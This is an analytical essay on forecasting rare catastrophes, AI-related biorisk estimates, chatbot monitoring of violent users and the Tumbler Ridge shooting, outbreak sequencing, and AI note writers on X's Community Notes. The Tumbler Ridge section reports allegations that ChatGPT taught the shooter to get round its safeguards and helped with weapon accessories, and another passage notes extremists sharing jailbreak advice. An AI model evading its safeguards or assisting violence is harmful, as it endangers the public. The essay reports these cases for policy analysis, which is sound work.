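Forecasters can also discuss a question before pooling their forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from different companies predict 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup, then exchange short messages until they agreed on a forecast. Averaging four of these agreed forecasts was more accurate than averaging twelve independent ones in 31 of the 44 events. The discussing models also did not differ significantly in accuracy from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, which is impressive for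 cheap models with no search tools and no news from the previous year. But Google's model did better alone than in discussion. Favourites also won 35 of the events, so the study is a poor guide to forecasting things that almost never happen.

It is also very hard to find out who is good at forecasting rare events. For example, two forecasters might assess a set of possible disasters that each have a true chance of 1%, with the first always saying 1% and the second always saying 3%. Each time a disaster doesn't happen, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.0008. Each time one does, the second's is better by 0.0392. One disaster therefore cancels out the advantage the more accurate forecaster gains from 49 questions on which nothing happens.

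The better forecaster gains an average of 0.0004 per question, but the standard deviation of that gain is about 0.004. The average lead reaches two standard errors when 0.0004 = 2 × 0.004 / √n, or after about 400 questions. The questions also have to be independent, so fifty questions about one epidemic don't count as fifty. At one question a year, separating a forecaster who is right from one who is wrong by a factor of three would take about four centuries.

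Actual disagreements can be much larger. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.01%, while the median biological-risk expert put it at 1%. The superforecasters have better records on ordinary questions and the experts know more biology, but neither group has a track record of forecasting extinction.

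### Estimates of AI-enabled biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) reports the most useful attempt to quantify this threat, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

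The survey then asked how particular AI abilities would change that figure. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. Two sets of safeguards lowered the 1.25% estimate to 0.4%. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round their restrictions), and the law would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Taken at face value, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, since they cut the chance of 100,000 or more deaths by 0.85 percentage points. But attackers can already download capable models whose developers have published the weights, so the 0.4% estimate assumes much tighter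 control of AI than exists today.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers now implied a risk of 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that they had put too much weight on the virology test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks and a stocked laboratory to attempt tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only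 group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The virologists overestimated most, predicting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%.

So forecasters had expected AI's high test scores to come later than they did, and then assumed too readily that AI would help beginners with lab work. AI may still have helped in the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on the experiment, estimates that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI probably also got further through the intermediate steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since built much more capable ones.

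The new panel's median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though AI had already passed the virology test. The two surveys used different panels and slightly different definitions, but the gap between 0.3% and 1.5% is a reason not to treat conditional forecasts as settled. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%.

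The middle half of the panel's original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, though this range narrowed a lot after the forecasters saw the results and one another's answers. The survey counts laboratory accidents as "human-caused", so the 0.2% estimate covers more than terrorism, and terrorism by small groups is only part of that.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) focuses on lone attackers and very small groups. Its model multiplies the number of people with relevant training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being caught, the share who would try in a given year and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. At present this gives a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic. The chance rises to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza and helps attackers plan, assuming no new safeguards.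 Eleven reviewers, six experts and five superforecasters, gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6% for these two scenarios.

Righetti's range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, so the absolute numbers are uncertain. The model is more useful for comparing the steps. Halving the number of people able to make a virus would halve the risk, and so would halving the chance that a release spreads, so people can debate which safeguard would cost less.

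### Early-warning teams and prediction markets

Annual estimates change slowly, so some groups look for warnings week by week. Sentinel, a small team of forecasters, searches the news for early signs of a global catastrophe and publishes probabilities for the most worrying developments. Health forecasters do similar work on outbreaks. After a cluster of hantavirus infections on a cruise ship, Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2026) gave a 2% chance that the WHO would declare an emergency over the virus that year. A forecast that low can help a hospital avoid buying equipment in a panic.

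Counting hits and misses is not enough to score such teams, because a team that warns about everything will never miss a disaster, and one that forecasts a 2% chance every week will almost always look right. The Biosecurity Forecasting Group's *Join our next forecasting round* announces a better test, a tournament of 25 questions about outbreaks and surveillance, with forecasts due by 15 September 2026. Humans compete against an AI model that gathers public data and forecasts on its own. Forecasts of case counts will provide some evidence of skill, but 25 questions are far too few to show who can foresee a rare catastrophe.

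In a 2005 survey, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. That forecast can't be judged on its own, even with the outcome known, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not an attack happens.

Prediction markets update faster than any panel, and their prices are often accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, which is worrying for anyone who wants to use these platforms to watch for catastrophes.

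Attackers could profit from prediction markets on their own attacks, or manipulate them. Suppose a contract costs 2 cents and pays $1 if a certain attack happens. The attacker could buy 10,000 contracts for $200 and collect $10,000 afterwards, so the market would help pay for the crime. The purchase might push up the price and give a warning, but other traders would not know whether the buyer was an attacker, a police officer with inside knowledge or someone who believed a rumour. An attacker who cared more about secrecy could sell contracts to keep the price low. This costs very little in a market with a few thousand dollars in it, but gets expensive in a large one because better-informed traders profit by buying.

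### Choosing safeguards and finding attackers

To choose a safeguard, a government needs to know how the risk would change if it acted, which is harder to forecast than whether an attack will happen. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions like this, around November 2025, the AI did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there thought AI had since improved but was still behind top superforecasters, and they were working on a benchmark to measure its performance on conditional questions.

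Even a good conditional forecast can mislead about whether a policy works. Governments may require DNA screening mainly when they already expect attacks, so years with screening could have more attacks than years without it, even if screening works. To estimate the effect of screening, the forecaster has to hold the level of threat fixed and change only the policy. AI can do this by working through thousands of combinations of circumstances, too many for a human, but nobody has yet shown that the answers are right. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the idea in *Freeciv*, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

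Forecasts of AI progress have been poor too. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. In one of his examples, a forecast from the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics. Estimates of misuse that depend on what AI will be able to do next year are prone to the same error.

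Forecasts are therefore most useful for ranking kinds of attack and comparing safeguards. Analysts can rarely use them to predict who will attack, where or on what day, because base rates describe large groups of people. Righetti estimates that about 0.3 in every million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make such a virus each year, the highest rate of any group in the model. There are about 150,000 of these people, so investigators who watched all of them could expect to wait 22 years for one attempt.

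## Noticing an attack in preparation

To find a particular attacker, investigators need someone to notice signs that the person is preparing. Friends and relatives are sometimes in a position to notice, and AI companies increasingly are too, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. If everyone misses the signs and the weapon is a disease, the next chance to detect the attack comes when people start to fall ill.

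### What attackers tell other people

Attackers often tell others what they intend to do before they do it, even when they act alone. Researchers who study violence call this leakage. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that in 64% of cases family or friends knew of the intention because the attacker had told them. *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (Vossekuil, Fein and colleagues, 2002) examined 37 American school attacks. In 81% of them at least one other person knew that the attacker was considering or planning the attack, and in 59% more than one person knew. Most of those who knew were other young people.

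Much of this knowledge never reaches the police. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States* (Silver, Simons and Craun 2018) examined 63 people who had carried out shootings. Of these, 56% had leaked their intent, including seven of the eight minors and 51% of the adults. When people noticed something worrying, they most often raised it with the future shooter. In 54% of cases at least one person who noticed did nothing, and in 41% somebody told the police.

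Tips also matter a lot in the plots that fail. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 86 foiled and completed plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. Observations by the police or the public had exposed more than 80% of the foiled ones. By contrast, *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014) traced how investigations of 225 people accused of terrorism began, and found that the bulk collection of phone records could have started at most 1.8% of those investigations.

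These figures don't measure the share of plots that people will catch through leakage. The studies of attackers mostly contain plots that nobody stopped, so any leakage in those cases was not enough. Studies of foiled plots leave out the plots that nobody discovered. Neither kind of study counts the people who talk about killing and never do it, who must vastly outnumber the attackers, so a teacher who hears a threat can't use the finding that 81% of school attackers leaked to work out the chance that this pupil will attack.

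The samples also consist mainly of shootings and bombings. A trained biologist planning to start a pandemic may be far more discreet than a 16-year-old with a grievance, but there are too few such cases to find out. For ordinary violence, the research suggests that the main gap is in reporting rather than detection technology. Often somebody already knows about the plan and needs a person to tell who will take it seriously without ruining a friend's life over a bad joke.

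### What AI companies see

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for plans of violence in ChatGPT conversations:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known ones.
2. A trained reviewer reads each flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation of the rules or pass the case on.
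3. Investigators examine the most serious cases more deeply, using structured criteria for the level of risk.
4. If they find an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, the company tells the police.

Most cases that lead to a ban end there, and the company tells nobody outside it. Humans review cases because a novelist, a frightened teenager or a killer could have written the same words. OpenAI also points out that some risks appear only over a long conversation or across several, so a system that checks one message at a time will miss them.

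The whole process depends on the model running on the company's computers. If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, the developer receives no conversations to scan and has no account to close. This takes some effort, so impulsive people may not bother. Careful attackers will, and strict monitoring gives them another reason to. Extremists already share advice on getting chatbots to drop their restrictions, according to research that ICCT cites, and they can share advice about local models in the same way.

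### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI had come across her eight months earlier. Over several days in June 2025, she described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, and the automated system flagged her account. About a dozen employees discussed what she had written, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some saw warning signs, and staff debated whether to tell the police. Mother Jones (2026) reports that company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent"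 risk. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

After OpenAI banned the shooter, she opened a second account, and the company's system for detecting returning banned users missed it. Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had found the second account only once the shooter's name was public.

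So the ban may have done some harm. It alerted the user that OpenAI had noticed her without alerting anyone who could have visited her, and it left the company watching an account she no longer used. Later reporting makes this look worse. In September, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) described an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get round its safeguards. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarised the same journalist's November report, which alleges that ChatGPT also helped with weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If this is right, some of the clearest warnings may have come after the ban.

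Why OpenAI didn't tell the police is disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints filed in September by people who were present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations played any part and says that the investigators report to him. British Columbia has also sued over the company's "failure to notify law enforcement" (*Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, Rossland Telegraph, 2026). The attorney general says that OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history (*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, Weichel,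 2026). Until more of that history is public, outsiders can't judge how alarming the June 2025 conversations would have looked to a reasonable reader at the time.

OpenAI has since changed its referral criteria. O'Leary said in the letter that they can now cover users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts help assess hard cases. OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police.

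O'Leary dated the looser criteria to "several months" before the letter, so they may have been in force before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI for the exact date of the change and got no answer. The date matters because new criteria don't affect an old case unless somebody reopens it. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, apparently saw the same problem. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked Altman to have every message flagged in the past year reassessed for referral to the RCMP. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

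The scanner worked in this case. The failure came later, when people had to decide what to do about a flag that was probably one of a great many, so the case is poor evidence for more scanning. Nobody knows whether a police visit in the summer of 2025 would have prevented the attack.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning an attack. An extremely good filter might catch 90% of the planners and wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag 900 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be planning an attack. If there were only 100 planners, the share would fall below 0.1%.

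A better filter reduces the imbalance but never quite removes it, because attackers are rare. Human reviewers then have to separate the 900 planners from the 100,000 innocent people. The table continues the example with two invented thresholds for calling the police. With the loose threshold, reviewers report 80% of the planners they see and 2% of the innocent people. With the strict one, they report 50% of the planners and 0.1% of the innocent people.

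| Stage | Planners | Innocent people | Planners as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | about 1 billion | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Referred, loose threshold | 720 | about 2,000 | 26% |
| Referred, strict threshold | 450 | about 100 | 82% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one finds 270 more planners but also sends the police after 1,900 more innocent people, about seven for each extra planner. Many people would accept that trade to prevent school shootings, though they might not if they were one of the seven, particularly in a country where armed police would come to their home. Even the loose threshold misses 280 of the 1,000 planners, and it finds none who use a local model.

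Reviewing the flags is manageable in this example if the filter judges each user only once. At half an hour each, 100,900 flags take about 50,000 hours, a year's work for 28 people. But if the filter judges every conversation separately, and each user has ten a week, it judges 520 billion conversations a year. The same error rate would then produce 52 million false flags and require over 14,000 full-time reviewers. To get back to 100,000 false flags, the filter could wrongly flag only about one conversation in 5 million. A company with too few reviewers has to require stronger evidence before flagging someone or spend only a few seconds on each flag, and either way it misses more planners.

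OpenAI already reports child sexual abuse material on this scale. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. But software can match a known abuse image against a database, and possessing the image is already a crime, whereas there is no database of sincere threats. The same page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, but its headline figures don't show how many cases OpenAI took to the police over violence. Without that number and some record of what the police found, outsiders can't tell which row of the table the company is closest to.

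### The privacy objection

The civil-liberties objection is that strangers read those 100,000 people's private conversations because of a software error, and police visit some of them for writing a thriller or saying something dreadful during a personal crisis. People who know this may stop telling a chatbot about their violent thoughts, which also removes the chance to talk them down.

A legal duty to report would make it worse, because a company penalized for staying silent but not for false alarms will report almost anything. After the shooting, the law professor Michael Geist argued against such a duty in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), saying companies should instead be more open about how they handle such cases. Elsewhere, Geist (2026) recalled that when Canada floated proactive monitoring and mandatory reporting for online platforms in 2021, critics warned of over-reporting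 and wider surveillance of lawful speech. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also rejects a simple duty to monitor and report, and would rather regulate how companies design their chatbots.

Police normally need a judge's permission to read somebody's private messages, but that check disappears if companies volunteer them. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article republished by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, makes this constitutional argument against the online safety bill that the government introduced in June 2026.

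The bill is milder than that suggests. It would make chatbot companies reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour and "implement emergency measures in crisis situations", according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. Companies would also have to disclose their criteria for escalating a chat to the RCMP, if they have any, but the clause does not set a threshold. The critics fear that companies will feel pressure to report chats anyway. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine at 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, and notes that later regulations will settle many of the details. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill engages. Parliament has not passed the bill, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed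 for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the committee would consider amendments in the new year.

Supporters of reporting have some good replies. Companies already scan the conversations and let employees read some of them, so a ban on referrals would leave most of the intrusion in place and lose the benefit. Society also accepts limits on confidentiality elsewhere. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a confidential assessment of a man who planned to kill sex workers, because the danger was clear, serious and imminent. Leaving the choice to companies also has drawbacks. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, argues that restricting access to chatbots would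 not settle what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

The comparison with psychiatrists is limited, because a psychiatrist has met the patient and sees perhaps a few hundred people, while the filter starts with a billion strangers. That seems to be a reason to put somebody between the company and the police. CIPPIC mentions one version that Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police need to know. In less urgent cases, the panel could start by having a mental health worker call the person. It would also have less reason than OpenAI to worry about publicity, and could publish how many referrals turned out to be justified. But it would still have to read private conversations, and somebody would have to stop its remit from growing to cover drugs, immigration or protest.

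### After a release

Several systems use AI to look for signs of an outbreak in news and health reports. HealthMap, run from Boston Children's Hospital, sent out an automated alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, and BlueDot, a Canadian company, picked up the outbreak the next day. *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* (Pekar et al., 2021) puts the first infection between mid-October and mid-November, at least six weeks earlier. The software found the reports quickly, but there was nothing for it to find until doctors in Wuhan noticed some unusual cases and somebody wrote about them.

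Sequencing can skip that wait. A laboratory reads millions of fragments of genetic material from patients or sewage, and software looks for ones that belong to a dangerous or unfamiliar virus. The software can also look for fragments that start as a known virus and continue as something else, which may be a sign of engineering. *Wastewater sequencing reveals early cryptic SARS-CoV-2 variant transmission* (Karthikeyan, Levy et al., 2022) reports that sequencing sewage in San Diego detected new Covid variants up to 14 days before sequencing patients' samples did. But the team knew which virus to look for, and a completely new one is harder to find.

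Models give widely different estimates of how early such systems would catch a new disease. In *Threat Net*, Sharma, Pannu and colleagues (2023) simulated a network of 200 American hospitals that sequences samples from emergency patients with respiratory illness. It had a 95% chance of detecting a virus like the one that causes Covid after 79 infections, or about one American in 4 million. *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) estimated that Wuhan had about 3,400 infections, roughly 0.03% of the city, when doctors detected the disease. Systematic hospital testing would have caught it at about 2,300, only three days sooner, and sewage monitoring would not have caught it any sooner. Sewage monitoring did better in smaller areas and for diseases that spread for a long time without symptoms, the kind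 an attacker who wanted to avoid hospitals' attention would choose.

A city that pays for more sequencing can detect a virus much earlier. Suppose that one sequenced fragment in 10 million comes from the virus when 1% of people have caught it in the past week, and that the software needs 100 such fragments to raise an alarm. A laboratory then has to read a billion fragments a week to detect the virus at that point. If infections double every three days and results take a week, about 6% of the city has had the virus by the time anybody knows. Reading ten times as many fragments would bring the alarm forward by ten days and lower that share to about 0.6%. Cutting the delay from a week to a day would reduce either share by three quarters.

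Sewage monitoring also avoids most of the problems with reading people's chats. Each sample mixes material from thousands of households, so a false alarm leads to another laboratory test rather than suspicion of an innocent person. The mixing also means that a true alarm provides very little information about who released the virus.

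## Checking false claims in public

An outbreak alarm is useful only if people believe it, and many will read it next to posts calling it a hoax. Somebody has to answer those posts quickly, where people see them. Community Notes is the best-documented attempt to do this, because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code. In June 2026 it faced a false claim that anybody could have checked in a few minutes.

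### One false post

Los Angeles held a mayoral primary on 2 June. The next night, an automated Associated Press feed of the results updated in two parts, a minute apart. The first part added about 24,000 votes for a group of candidates that included the incumbent, Karen Bass. The second added the votes for Spencer Pratt, a conservative challenger. Across both parts, Pratt gained 21,870 votes and Bass 12,850. Somebody took a screenshot between the two updates, and posts on X soon claimed that Pratt had won none of 24,000 new ballots. One post got 4.6 million views.

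Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, went through the public data a week later in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. She counted 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim, and X showed none of the notes. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, with links to the county's results page and other public counts. The Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles had checked the county's records and called the claim false.

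Raters can call a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". If the bridging algorithm doesn't classify the note as Helpful or Not Helpful based on their ratings, the note stays hidden with the status "Needs More Ratings". Nearly all the accurate notes about Pratt kept that status, even though many people had rated them.

### How the algorithm scores a note

Twitter, as X was then called, at first used a simple rule: a note appeared if 84% of its ratings were favourable. A large enough group of like-minded people could get almost anything past that rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the paper named after the programme's pilot, replaced it with a model that tries to predict every rating:

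predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall mean, or how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of rater u.
- i_n is the quality of note n.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The software finds the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. It infers viewpoints from which raters tend to agree with each other, without any labels for left-wing or right-wing, and on X these viewpoints follow politics closely. i_n measures the approval that leniency and shared viewpoints can't explain. X's public documentation puts the standard threshold for showing a note at i_n = 0.40.

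Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and their viewpoints are +1 on the right and −1 on the left. Twenty people rate each of two notes.

| | Right-leaning raters who approve | Left-leaning raters who approve | Overall approval | Note quality (i_n) | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.5 | Yes |
| Note B | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.2 | No |

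For Note B, the model must predict 1 for the right and 0 for the left. That requires 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0, so the note's viewpoint, f_n, is 0.5 and its quality, i_n, is only 0.2. Both sides like Note A equally, so its viewpoint is zero and its quality is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The old 84% rule would have shown Note B and hidden Note A.

The real calculation also pulls every note's quality score towards zero. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that this pull stays the same however many people rate the note, while each new rating adds evidence to counter it. A note with few ratings therefore scores low even if everyone who rated it liked it. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out another weakness: the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. Someone who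 opens the links counts no more than someone who doesn't, and organised groups can try to manipulate the result.

The corrections about Pratt seem to have followed the same pattern as Note B. One side had a strong reason to want the rumour to be true, and DiResta concludes that a motivated faction can in effect veto a basic fact-check. That's a serious flaw, but the same requirement also kept out some bad notes. Eight of the 60 notes argued that the rumour was true, and X's own AI drafting tool produced another that confirmed the screenshot's numbers even though they were one minute out of date.

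The formula measures agreement, so a falsehood that both sides believe could pass. But the notes that X shows seem quite accurate, at least on some topics. A study of notes about Covid vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate.

### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let developers connect AI systems that propose notes, though humans still do all the rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works and reports on the largest of these systems, the Community Writer, which X's own team runs.

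A new AI writer starts on probation. Of its 50 latest notes, 95% must link to working web pages and 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. Another model checks whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinions. After that, a post goes through five stages.

1. **Feeds.** Users can formally request a note, or they can reply to a post with something like "@grok is this true?". X sorts the posts into four feeds according to how much of this they attract. The smallest feed gets about 430 posts a day, the largest about 24,400. Posts reach the largest feed sooner, at a median age of 185 minutes against 604 for the smallest, but far fewer of them need a note.
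2. **Quotas.** X subtracts a writer's Not Helpful notes from its Helpful ones and divides by all its notes, leaving out recent ones that hardly anyone has rated. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500.
3. **Drafting.** The Community Writer first predicts which posts could end up with a Helpful note and drops most of the others. Two versions of Grok, the AI model built into X, then search the web and X and write up to three drafts each, or decline if the post isn't misleading or the sources are too thin.
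4. **Rejection.** Further models throw out drafts that raters would probably dislike, that repeat recent mistakes, or whose sources don't match the picture or video in the post.
5. **Deletion.** The Community Writer checks the ratings on its notes every minute and withdraws notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The first four stages filter out most posts. Over four weeks, 682,889 posts entered the largest feed. The Community Writer considered about 117,000 of them, drafted notes for about 77,000 and submitted notes on 8,981. X showed notes on 946 of those.

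Those four weeks ran from 2 to 29 June 2026, which includes the days when the Pratt rumour was spreading. Across all feeds, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, while using 22% of the ratings. When both it and another writer proposed notes on the same post, its note came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. Much of this work added to what people were already doing, since 42% of the posts with a Helpful note had no human proposal. In the year after X admitted AI writers, Helpful notes per day rose by 86%.

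AI writing improves the supply of notes, but every stage aims at notes that raters will approve, which differs slightly from correcting the falsehoods that matter most. A system that learns from past ratings will learn to avoid subjects on which raters deadlock, and one that deletes notes after a few hostile ratings may withdraw an accurate correction because one party dislikes it. This is a sensible way to save volunteers' time, but it means that a lot more AI writing could leave partisan election rumours almost uncorrected. Thirteen of the notes in the Pratt data came entirely from AI writers, and they did no better than the rest.

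X has also tried combining human and AI writers in its Collaborative Notes, where an AI drafts a note and rewrites it as contributors suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes. The suggestions improved the notes, particularly when somebody challenged the draft's main claim. X still showed these notes less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, mostly because too few people took part.

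### Why the success rates differ

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that AI notes reached Helpful status twice as often as human ones. Li and Bakker, who built their own AI writer and ran it on X for three months, found the opposite.

| Study | Period | Notes counted | AI success | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | All notes on all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
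| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | One AI writer's notes, and human notes on the same posts | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Miller and colleagues | June 2026 | For AI, posts on which the Community Writer submitted a note; for humans, notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings | 7.9% to 10.5%, depending on the feed | 10.4% |

Most of the disagreement comes from which posts each study counts. Humans can write notes on any post, and their notes on posts that hardly anyone will see or rate lower the human average in the R Street figures. AI writers only receive posts that users have already flagged. Li and Bakker found that the success rate of human notes on flagged posts was about twice the human rate in R Street's figures.

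The AI notes in their study also arrived late, because X released a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and having fewer ratings lowers a note's score for the reason given above. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, 0.21 against 0.18. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all marked a larger share of the AI notes helpful, though the difference was smallest on the right. The AI notes' advantage was clearest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

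So AI notes are probably at least as good as typical human ones. The Community Writer's lower rate in June is consistent with this, because it was working through much larger feeds, where fewer posts deserve a note.

AI has helped least with speed. In the R Street Institute data, the median time from submission to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A model can write a note in minutes, but the note then has to wait for people to judge it.

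Most notes never get a verdict. Among those that did, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were judged Helpful. Dividing the success rates by these figures shows that only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received a verdict. The other 80% and 87% stayed under "Needs More Ratings", but that label fits only about half of undecided notes. Miller and colleagues report that 54% had fewer than ten ratings, in practice the minimum for becoming Helpful, while the rest had reached ten and still had no verdict. More volunteers would help some of the first group get a verdict, but would do much less for notes like the ones about Pratt, which had enough ratings but divided the raters.

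### How many false posts get a note

In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, checked posts on X that spread false claims about the coming midterm elections and found that 93.1% had no Community Note. *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. According to *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (IBTimes UK, 2026), the posts spreading 23 of the 27 falsehoods that NewsGuard tracked went unflagged.

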